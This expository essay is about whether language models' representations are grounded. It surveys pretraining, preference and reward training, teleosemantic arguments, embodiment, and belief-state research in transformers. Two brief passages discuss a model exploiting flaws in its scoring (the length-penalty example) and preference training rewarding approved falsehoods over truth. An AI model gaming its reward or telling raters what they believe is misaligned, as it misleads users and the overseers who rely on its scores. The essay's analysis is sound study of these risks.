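# Grounding in language models: structure learned from text and structure shaped by bodily needs

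## Language models, needs and the grounding problem

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text in existing documents. An animal's nervous system is shaped by the need to keep the body supplied with water, food and warmth, and the animal dies if it goes without them for too long. Both processes produce representations, which are patterns of activity inside a network that carry information the network uses. Grounding is whatever connects a representation to the things it is about. Philosophers and AI researchers argued over whether symbols or text alone could provide grounding well before the current models existed. The dispute has sharpened because these models write competently about a world they have learned about only from text.

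Bodily needs and text prediction reward different distinctions. If two springs look alike but one is brackish, a thirsty animal that cannot tell them apart suffers for it the same day. A model that predicts text gains nothing from telling them apart unless somebody has written about the difference, and then it may learn the difference without ever having been thirsty. The model does gain from knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, which is no use to an animal looking for water. Any training objective can therefore be examined by asking which distinctions it rewards a system for keeping.

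### Learning from text

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or word pieces such as "-ing", drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that training adjusts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models. The largest has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and a vector of 6,144 numbers for each, so the lookup table alone holds about 1.5 billion numbers. Sixty-one layers of computation then mix information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in "the river bank" and "the savings bank" but has a different vector in each phrase after the later layers. The network uses the final vector to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into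 probabilities that add up to one.

A toy example from a textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Speech and Language Processing*, shows the arithmetic. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The document actually continues with "all". The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

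loss = −log p(actual next token) = −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82

Had the document continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. In this example, the adjustment raises the score for "all" in proportion to 0.56, the gap between 0.44 and 1, and lowers the other three scores in proportion to their probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If repeated steps bring the probability of "all" to 0.60, the loss falls to about 0.51. This stage of training, called pretraining, repeats the process at every position in the corpus, which for the largest K2-Horizon model means 15.1 trillion tokens.

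Predicting the next token well takes more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin give sentences that a model can complete only if it has picked up that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, or that Virginia Woolf wrote "A Room of One's Own". Their last example is "The professor said that he". If professors in a corpus are mostly "he", expecting "he" lowers the loss, just as expecting the correct square root does. Over a large corpus, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context. If half of all writers get a date wrong, the best-scoring model gets it wrong half the time too, unless the context helps it distinguish careful writers from careless ones.

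Not all pretraining text is written by people. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, much of it with an earlier language model. For one subset of 44 billion tokens, the team asked a model to write to a specification, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and kept a response only if code confirmed that it met every requirement. Selection can therefore add some information about correctness to a pretraining corpus, although the model that trains on it still only predicts the next token.

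### Learning from ratings and results

Developers usually train language models further after pretraining. In instruction tuning, they apply the same loss to a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, so the model is still imitating text that somebody else supplied. Preference training departs further from imitation, because people choose which of two possible continuations of a conversation they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

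A third method scores results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model samples its own responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each response a number, and training shifts probability towards the higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. One of the paper's prompts was a competition problem to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A response that ended in 117 earned a reward of 1 and any other response earned 0, so nobody had to write out the reasoning for the model to copy.

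In pretraining, the model is scored on its guesses about what someone wrote, while in this later training it is scored on what it wrote itself. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton bases a case against imitation on that difference. The source of the score matters because a rater's preference depends on what the rater believes and enjoys reading, whereas the number of pairs is 117 whatever anyone prefers. When the training signal comes from checking an answer against a fact like this, engineers call it a verifiable reward.

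### The Chinese dictionary

The classic statement of the grounding problem, Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), concerns an older kind of AI called symbol systems. These programs combine and rearrange tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can read the output of such a program as being about horses, but the program would run the same way if nobody did. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads.

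Harnad's example is a person who must learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters leads only to more strings. This is very hard but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks a language. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought the task would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language. He adds in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. In hindsight, that footnote may be the most important line in the paper, because it describes the kind of data language models would be trained on some thirty years later.

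Harnad's solution begins with the senses. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight can identify a zebra the first time they see one, using only the description "horse with stripes". Most words can be grounded through definitions in this way, provided that some words are grounded outside the dictionary. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) turns this condition into a graph problem of finding how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions alone.

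Harnad did not think that neural networks had the grounding problem, as long as they were not used as symbol systems. In his 1990 proposal, a network would take in sensory input, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and learn which features go with the name "horse". A language model is also a neural network, but it takes in tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that replacing symbols with vectors does not seem to solve the problem. The model appears to be on a "carousel of numbers", relating vectors only to other vectors, much as a dictionary defines words only by other words.

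The vectors differ from Harnad's symbols in one respect. The written character for "horse" has an arbitrary shape, while training places the vector for "horse" close to the vectors of words that writers use in similar contexts. Researchers disagree about whether a vector learned from usage alone can be about horses. Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, argues that it cannot, because grounding through words depends on direct grounding through the senses and movement, which language models lack. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful. They argue that text carries information about the world its writers live in, and that training can select internal states because they carry that information. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that the problem remains unsolved. Part of the trouble is that "grounding" has at least five senses in this literature, and the parties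 have to agree on which one counts.

It is not clear that language models' abilities bear directly on the grounding problem. Harnad allowed in 1990 that engineers who want only performance have no reason to demand intrinsic meaning. But the same paper treats the absurd mistakes of that period's programs as symptoms of missing grounding. A program might describe a scene well but lack the information that a telephone stays put after someone hangs up and leaves the room. This was a poor forecast of how text-trained systems would fail, because current models seldom make such mistakes. Harnad now admits to surprise at what ChatGPT can do and looks for the explanation in constraints that language itself imposes at very large scale. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that behaviour is weak evidence either way until researchers have characterised the representations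 and processes that produce it.

### Having a body and having needs

If Harnad is right, an animal's senses let it connect symbols to things in the world, not only to other symbols. A security camera also takes in light, but nothing is at stake for it. An animal, by contrast, is an embodied agent with needs. An embodied agent is a system whose actions change its body and surroundings, and whose later options depend on those changes. A need is an internal variable that must stay within limits for the agent to keep functioning, and that the agent's actions can affect. A rat's body water is a need, because the rat dies if the level falls too far and drinking raises it. Homeostasis is the regulation of such variables around a viable level.

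Engineers can specify a machine's needs fairly directly. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) represents them as a list of bounded variables, such as available energy, strain on the actuators and heat. A penalty rises as the variables leave their preferred ranges, and a weight sets how much that penalty counts relative to the machine's assigned task. The variables track whether the machine can keep operating, separately from how well it performs the task.

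Some writers treat having a body and having needs as inseparable. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), for example, describes an embodied agent's fundamental drive as continuing to exist. Ordinary machines suggest that bodies and needs can be separated. A warehouse robot that runs on mains power is embodied, in that setting a shelf down in an aisle leaves it one aisle fewer to drive through. But it receives electricity whatever it does, and technicians replace its worn parts on a schedule. It still has some need, though not much, because driving heats its motors and they must not overheat. A battery-powered robot that has to find its own way to the charger has greater needs.

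A system can also have variables named after needs but have nothing at stake. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) discusses Reachy, a robot in a simulated body with variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity. Reachy produces two-syllable pseudowords, a caregiver's responses change the variables, and the variables shape what Reachy utters next. Depleting them does not make Reachy any less capable, so they are not needs under the definition above. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A low battery or a damaged sensor counts if it is part of the agent's control system and affects the agent's continued operation, but not if it is merely described in text, as when a language model's prompt reads "your battery is at 4 per cent".

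An agent can have a need it does not sense. For example, a robot without a temperature sensor can still burn out. The robot cannot learn much from overheating it does not detect, though such failures may well affect which designs the manufacturer keeps. For a need to shape what an individual agent learns, the agent generally has to sense its own bodily state, which is called interoception, or at least receive some other signal before the damage is done.

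### Ground truth and its substitutes

An animal that mistakes brackish water for fresh is corrected regardless of anyone's opinion. The correction comes from ground truth, a fact or outcome, fixed independently of the model and its evaluators, that makes an output right or wrong. Machine learning uses the term more loosely. In the glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms*, it covers any known correct output, whether from human labelling, sensors or simulation. Under the stricter definition, a human label is evidence about the truth, often very good evidence. For example, two radiologists can agree that a growth is harmless and both be wrong.

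Pretraining has a ground truth in the strict sense, because the next token in a document is fixed regardless of what the model predicts. But this truth is only about the text of the document, which may be inaccurate.

Developers often can't check an answer against the facts when they need to, so they rely on a stand-in such as a human rating, a scoring checklist or a model judge, which is a second language model that scores the first one's output. A stand-in is a stable substitute for ground truth if it keeps tracking the truth when the wording, the model, the judge or the optimisation pressure changes. For example, a model judge that hasn't been told the answer to the problem about pairs of numbers might still give grades that match correctness almost every time on a first batch of solutions. That agreement might not hold if somebody rewrites the wrong solutions in a more confident style,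 uses a different model to produce the solutions or brings in another judge. Training a model to earn high grades is probably the hardest case, because training raises the probability of whatever scores well, including output that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Clay and colleagues guarded against a small version of this problem in an experiment that rewarded a model for output containing a particular line from a film. They added a length penalty to keep the model from collecting the reward by rambling.

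Researchers can learn what structure each kind of training builds by looking inside text-trained networks and agents with needs to find out which distinctions each has kept. They don't need to agree about meaning to do this. Whether that structure is grounded is partly a philosophical question, because experiments can help only once it is clear what relation to the world would count as grounding. Another question is whether prompts or evaluations can replace the missing ground truth when a model has no direct contact with the facts it writes about or with the consequences of getting them wrong, and whether they still work once someone starts optimising against them.

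## What "grounded" can mean, and whether word vectors refer to anything

An engineer who connects a chatbot to a database may call its answers grounded. A psychologist may use the same term for the link between the word "football" and the experience of kicking a football. Harnad's problem is separate from both and concerns how symbols could have a meaning of their own. Arguments about language models go wrong when they switch between these senses.

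### Five senses of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five senses, and a system can have one kind of grounding while lacking another:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium have it. Hardly anyone has seen or handled the stuff, so the same thoughts have little sensorimotor grounding.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements within the same system. CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions, has a little of this. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it has referential grounding, because its training rewards only correct matches.
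- Relational grounding connects words to other words. The meaning of "and" lies almost entirely in the inferences it permits, and there is no object for it to refer to.
- Communicative grounding is agreement between speakers about what they are discussing. Two children can settle which dragon in their game is the wicked one, although no dragon exists for the word to refer to.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, looked up symptoms in a base of medical rules. It had no sensation of heat to connect with the word "fever".

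Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding bears on Harnad's problem. They say that linking "football" to a mental image doesn't explain what makes the image about footballs, and that linking it to a database entry has the same problem. Harnad replied to the first version of their paper in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), and agreed that reference was the issue. But he describes the connection between "apple" and apples as an ability to recognise apples and do things with them, which involves real apples and not only images. The objection to linking words with images therefore seems to miss part of what he proposed.

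### The case against text alone

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways, posing as the other. The argument against the octopus has three premises:

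1. The octopus receives only form, meaning the signals and their order.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. For Bender and Koller, that something is what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Nobody can learn this relation from form alone.

If the premises hold, the octopus has not learned what any message means, and neither has a model that learns only from text. Any meaning in the octopus's replies comes from the castaway who reads them.

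Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never come across the objects involved. Current models give plausible answers to questions like that, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the octopus answers both castaways and they may never notice the switch. The new version is harder to refute, but only because it no longer predicts any failure. The third premise is the doubtful one, because what the castaways write, and therefore the order of the signals, depends partly on the fact that coconuts fall, float and taste good.

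Harnad reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to intentions. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, his reply to other philosophers, sets out his current position that there are two ways to ground a word. A learner can ground it directly by trial and error, as a forager does by finding out which mushrooms are safe and which make people ill, or indirectly, through a definition made of words the learner has already grounded. Definitions alone would lead in a circle, as in the Chinese dictionary, but about 1,000 directly grounded words may be enough for a person to reach all the others. A language model has no directly grounded words, so Harnad concludes that it cannot use definitions to ground any others.

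Someone suggested to Harnad that language models might learn about the world the way blind people learn a great deal about colour, from what sighted people tell them. He replied in *Vector Grounding?* that blind people understand such descriptions through their own ample direct experience. On his account, only the learner has to be grounded, so a person can learn what an okapi is from a chatbot even if the words mean nothing to the chatbot. Harnad can therefore accept that language models are excellent teachers and still accuse them of "cheating" with a gigantic set of crib notes.

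His argument depends on the premise that direct grounding requires sensing and acting. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject that premise and replace it with an idea from the philosophy of biology.

### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantic theories hold that the meaning of an internal state depends on the function that past selection gave it. The standard example is a frog that snaps its tongue at small dark things moving across its view, which are usually flies. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past, the frog snaps at that too, because the same cells in its visual system fire. We would naturally call this a mistake, but correlation alone cannot explain why, because the firing correlates very well with small dark moving things, and the pellet is one of those.

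The function of the frog's cells is to signal flies, because their firing led earlier frogs to eat flies and so leave more offspring. Likewise, a heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump because pumping kept past animals alive. When a pellet sets off the frog's cells, they fail to perform their function and so misrepresent the pellet as a fly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take a set of conditions for referential grounding from theories of this kind. A state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. Evolution or learning must also have selected the state for carrying it. Smoke carries information about fire, but no process selected it for doing so, and it cannot misrepresent fire.

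Selection does not settle exactly what the frog's cells represent, which is an old difficulty for this kind of theory. Flies, frog food and small dark moving things were nearly always the same objects in the frog's pond, so detecting any of the three would explain why its ancestors survived. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this worry misguided if the theory is treated as a scientific explanation. That seems reasonable for frogs, since little depends on whether the content is "fly" or "food". It is harder to accept for language models, because what is true and what people write also coincide most of the time, and the dispute is largely about which of the two training selects for.

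### A selection history for vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet all these conditions. Text carries information about its writers' world, so the harder task is to show that training gives any of a model's internal states the function of carrying that information. Success at predicting the next token depends only on the text, so they look for a further function that the model performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

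Their answer changed between versions of the paper. In 2023 they relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict how people rank a language model's outputs, and its scores then train the language model. They also suggested that a prompt containing worked examples could set a temporary standard of success that depended on the world. The 2025 revision extends the first argument to preference training in general, including methods that use people's choices without a separate scoring model. It also adds a more tentative argument that pretraining alone can sometimes supply the function.

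The argument from preference training uses a simplified case, in which judges choose whichever of two responses contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Suppose one internal state carries information about which city is the capital of France. That information helps the model produce winning responses, so the state persists through training because of it. The state then has the function of tracking France's capital, and whether it succeeds depends on France. The model does not have to be very accurate, because a state can have the function of tracking capitals and still get some of them wrong, much as the frog's cells do with pellets.

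According to the argument from pretraining, a network of limited size can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation it describes than by memorising sentences, because there are far more possible descriptions than situations. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is a small model that learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found the state of the board encoded inside the model, and when they altered that encoding, the predicted moves changed to match. But fixed rules decide which moves are legal in Othello, and most writing isn't governed by such rules, so Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that pretraining provides grounding only for limited domains.

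Coelho Mollo and Millière quote an objection from the philosopher Grindrod. He finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" such as preference training could make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, when pretrained models are already impressive without it. They answer that impressiveness is separate from meaning, since very simple organisms have meaningful internal states and an impressive system might have none. Their reply works, but it implies that referential grounding, as they define it, explains little of what language models can do.

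### Information at second hand

Harnad thinks testimony can ground a word only for a learner who already has some grounded words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a causal chain that preserves the information is enough, and people rely on such chains whenever they talk about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to be right on the narrow question of information, because a thermometer's reading still carries information about the temperature after it is sent by radio and a person reads it out.

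Human writers make the information less reliable in a systematic way. If every chronicle copies the same wrong date for a battle, a model's internal state learned from those chronicles will reflect the error. A historian who has only the chronicles has the same problem, but historians can sometimes excavate the battlefield. A model in pretraining has only text, and checking that text against the world would not lower the loss. In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case.

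### Selected for truth or for approval

The simplified case of preference training assumes that judges reward truth, but real judges reward what they believe and what they like to read. Suppose most judges believe the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Most will then prefer a response that repeats the myth to one that denies it. Training will therefore reward an internal state that tracks what people believe about the Great Wall more than one that tracks what an astronaut could see.

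A population of frogs that ate only pellets would starve, so snapping had to catch flies to keep helping frogs survive. Training on approval, by contrast, reinforces an approved falsehood just as strongly as an approved truth. By the standards of teleosemantics, then, a state that was reinforced because it led to approval may have the function of tracking approval.

This weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Nearly every judge knows the capital of France, and they know it because of facts about France. When a state that tracks capitals leads to answers the judges approve, those facts help explain its success. Preference training can therefore select for truth wherever the judges are reliable. Even a state that tracks only their approval is about something in the world, since the judges are part of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière have probably shown that preference training can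 ground some states in something, but they have not ruled out that a state that seems to be about the Great Wall is about people's opinions of it. Checking the result automatically reduces this doubt, at least where the check is correct.

### Functions without survival

The frog's cells got their function by helping frogs survive, and it is not obvious that anything comparable happens to a language model. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that carrying the information must have helped "the system's persistence and/or reproduction". Developers do keep models that score well and discard others, which resembles selective breeding. But most of training adjusts the states inside a single model, and bad answers don't threaten that model's persistence.

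The 2025 paper relies on the broader idea that learning within one individual can also confer functions, which seems hard to deny. Confusing "b" with "d" doesn't threaten a child's survival, yet a teacher's corrections shape states whose function is to tell the letters apart. A strict survival requirement would rule out much of what people learn at school. One could reply that children care about approval because their ancestors needed other people to stay alive, but that link to survival is very indirect.

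Cojocariu rejects the use of teleosemantics here and argues that grounding takes more than having a function. On his view, organisms achieve grounding through an encounter with the world in which things matter to them, and language coordinates with that encounter without creating it. No result about a model's training could meet this requirement, because the requirement is about what kind of thing the model is. Accepting it would mean that language models are not grounded, but it would also replace the question of what a state refers to with the question of what matters to the system that has it.

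The looser standard may also be too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, pointed out that engineers tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour too. If tuning by people is enough for reference, a well-adjusted thermostat may contain a state that refers to temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept this, because they treat reference as a modest property that very simple systems can have.

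Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two models would give identical answers, but they hold that only the trained model's states refer to anything, because the other has no history of selection. On this view, no test of behaviour or inspection of the weights could establish reference without some knowledge of how the model came about.

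### Words with histories

Another argument concerns the words themselves rather than internal states. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. They compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a logic student called Luke who sends it as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the result.

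Luke's only source is one mistaken sentence he has just read. Everything he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel better, and he could not tell the two men apart. His word still refers to Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech. This is awkward for Harnad, who ties direct grounding to the ability to recognise things, although he could answer that such a speaker has grounded "tree" and many other words.

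The text that a language model learns from also has a history that leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether a model belongs to the linguistic community. They leave that question open but describe Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a human who presumably wants to be understood, so that intuition may depend partly on features that a language model lacks.

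Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that such features are essential. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes she has seen the flying animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, even if everyone around her could see the equipment and thought she meant that. Her intention therefore helps to determine what "bat" means. They extend the point to all words, since an intention is needed even to settle which language or dialect someone is speaking. They hold that language models have no such intentions, and that their outputs, however useful, strictly mean nothing.

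Borrowing a meaning from other speakers does not obviously avoid the problem. If Sita repeats an overheard remark about a bat, the original speaker's intention fixes the meaning. When a language model composes a new sentence about a bat, there may be no original speaker whose intention could fix the meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some intention may be necessary, but only an implicit one to use words as the community does, which even a small child has. They warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

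The bat example may also prove less than it seems to. A model usually writes in reply to a prompt, and a question about wildlife in the attic leaves little doubt about which kind of bat is meant. The model's later layers also give an ambiguous word different vectors in different contexts, as they do with "bank". This difference is a fact about the model that could help determine which meaning the word has, even though it is not an intention in the ordinary sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain why only a full intention could determine the meaning.

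Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their conclusion covers only the words a model produces. The word "Peano" on a photocopied page also refers to Peano, but nobody infers that the photocopier contains a state about him. The externalist argument could therefore be right about a model's output even if the model's vectors refer to nothing.

### Getting round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models do not solve the grounding problem but get round it, by using text whose authors have already done the grounding. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On one route the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. For a question asked in situation h, P_human(h) is the set of claims that a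 well-informed person could draw from the texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that the texts support every claim in it. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. It would have failed even if it had stated the real policy as well, because one unsupported claim is enough.

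The same formalism shows that a prompt may reveal little about the user's situation. Two passengers might both type "Can I get a refund?" when only one has a flexible ticket. An answer that is safe for both can contain only claims that hold in both situations. In general, the safe claims are the intersection of P_human(h) over every situation h that could have produced the prompt.

A claim can be sound in this sense and still be false, because a mistake that appears in all the reliable texts passes the test. The test also rejects correct guesses that go beyond those texts. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their benchmark as relative to human knowledge. It is a stand-in for ground truth, and a fairly good one where the texts are good.

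Their argument about grounding rests on an arrow in the diagram that represents experience and connects people directly to the world. The model has no such arrow. They argue that a model learns only that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. If some internal state does track Paris, it does so only through the people who wrote the training text. Adding cameras or robot sensors does not change their conclusion, because they count pixels and sensor readings as further representations.

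The diagram illustrates this conclusion more than it supports it, because whoever draws it decides which systems get the arrow. On most accounts, signals from the retina are representations too. If they connect a person to the world but a camera's signals do not connect a robot to it, something else must explain the difference. Floridi and colleagues appeal to human experience. Harnad agrees that language models lack grounding, but he calls the arrow a "pale abstraction" of what grounding requires, the capacity to act on things. Floridi and colleagues also attribute hallucinations, meaning claims that the texts do not support, to the missing arrow. Lack of grounding may contribute, but people also make things up despite having every kind of grounding.

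### Reference, understanding and consciousness

Appealing to experience changes the subject from reference to consciousness. Luke refers to Peano even though he understands almost nothing about him. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual cortex, which represent edges although nobody thinks they understand what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only this basic kind of aboutness for language models and explicitly leave understanding and consciousness aside.

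Harnad also distinguishes grounding from feeling. In *Language writ large*, he says that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that nobody can explain why a robot with fully grounded words would need to feel anything. Fully grounding a robot's words would therefore leave open whether it is conscious. Similarly, being certain that ChatGPT feels nothing doesn't by itself give a reason to deny that its vectors refer to anything.

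### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. Language models show that prediction doesn't need grounding. Motivation does, they argue, because symbols alone give an agent no reason to prefer one state to another. To learn about causes, an agent must act in an environment that responds consistently, and to learn from experience it also needs feedback on which outcomes are better. They argue that this environment doesn't have to be physical, so intelligence doesn't require a body.

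One proposed example is a language model with memory and software tools that must earn a certain sum online within a fixed time. It might sell code fixes, compare what each kind of work brings in and do more of what pays. A cooperative person sets the goal and handles chores such as identity checks, but contributes no ideas. The model's own assessment of its work does not determine whether the money arrives, so this agent would receive real correction without having a body.

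The argument is persuasive against the view that only physical objects can correct an agent, but it depends heavily on its definitions, as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. Their "grounding" combines reference with feedback, and they count human preference ratings as grounded feedback without asking whether the raters are right. They also treat survival as just one difficult, long-running goal among others. But an animal that fails to find water dies, while the online agent could miss its earnings target and keep running.

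Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, because they think grounding depends on the history of selection. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and separate software carries them out. The language model receives no further training from the robot's successes or failures, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. RT-2 trains a model that already handles images and text to produce robot actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can give the model's states new functions tied to physical success. The strength of that tie is debatable, because RT-2 learns from recorded demonstrations, and its training rewards matching the recorded movement whether or not RT-2's own attempt would have succeeded.

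## What structure predicting text builds inside a model

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about pretraining depends on the testable claim that a network of limited size predicts text better by tracking the situation behind it than by memorising sentences. The mathematics of prediction makes this claim more exact by specifying what information from the past a perfect predictor must keep and what it can discard. Researchers have found the necessary information fairly reliably inside small networks trained on artificial problems, where they know in advance what to look for. There is much less evidence from models trained on ordinary text.

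### A diary that never mentions the weather

Suppose each entry in a diary is either "umbrella" or "no umbrella". The weather is either rain or sun, and today's weather has a 0.9 probability of continuing tomorrow. The diarist writes "umbrella" with probability 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it is sunny. A model that learns to predict the next entry can only infer the weather from the entries.

Start from even odds of rain. If the first entry is "umbrella", Bayes' rule gives

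P(rain) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The weather may change overnight, so the forecast for the next day is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second "umbrella" then raises the probability of rain to

P(rain) = (0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

Keeping this running probability lowers the loss. A model that used only the latest entry would give "umbrella" a probability of about 0.64 after any umbrella day, but after two umbrella days in a row the correct probability is about 0.70.

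Researchers call the running probability a belief state, although the term doesn't imply that a model is convinced of anything. An ideal predictor needs nothing else from the past. If the diary also recorded breakfasts that the diarist chose by tossing a coin, two histories with the same umbrellas and different breakfasts would lead to the same belief state, so the predictor could treat them as the same. Old umbrella entries also matter very little. Five umbrellas in a row put the probability of rain at 0.964, and changing the first of them to "no umbrella" lowers it only to 0.956. Ignoring that change would raise the average loss on the next entry by about 0.00003, so a network with limited capacity can probably reduce its loss more by using that capacity for something else.

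Two histories can give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a coin toss. Someone who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that a coin toss comes next, followed by a 0. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is a 1 three times out of four. A model that merged these two histories would predict the next digit just as well but the following one worse. Because training scores the model at every position, an ideal predictor has to separate any two histories that lead to different expectations about the future, even if the difference only appears many tokens later.

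### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They trained it on sequences made up of three different letters, generated by a process with three hidden states. The theory gives the exact belief an ideal predictor would hold after each sequence. These beliefs form an intricate fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state.

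The researchers recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sequence, and fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations at each position to the ideal beliefs. The fractal appeared, and it had emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

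Another experiment tested whether the network keeps distinctions that don't affect the next bit but do affect later ones. The source produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The belief states could be read only from all the layers together, which makes sense because the final layer only has to predict the next bit.

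This work showed that the network contains belief states, but not how it updates them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, traced part of the updating to attention heads, the components that move information between positions. The heads apply an approximate version of Bayes' rule in parallel, instead of one entry at a time. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 45 models, whose activations move along one direction as the tokens favour one value of a hidden cause over another.

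Ordinary text has many hidden causes, such as the topic, the speaker and the speaker's mood, and tracking every combination of them would take many dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes whose outputs they combined into a single token. Tracking all the combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular directions. When the researchers added noise to the tokens so that separate tracking would lose some predictive information, the networks still learned to track the processes separately first, and used more dimensions only later in training, if at all.

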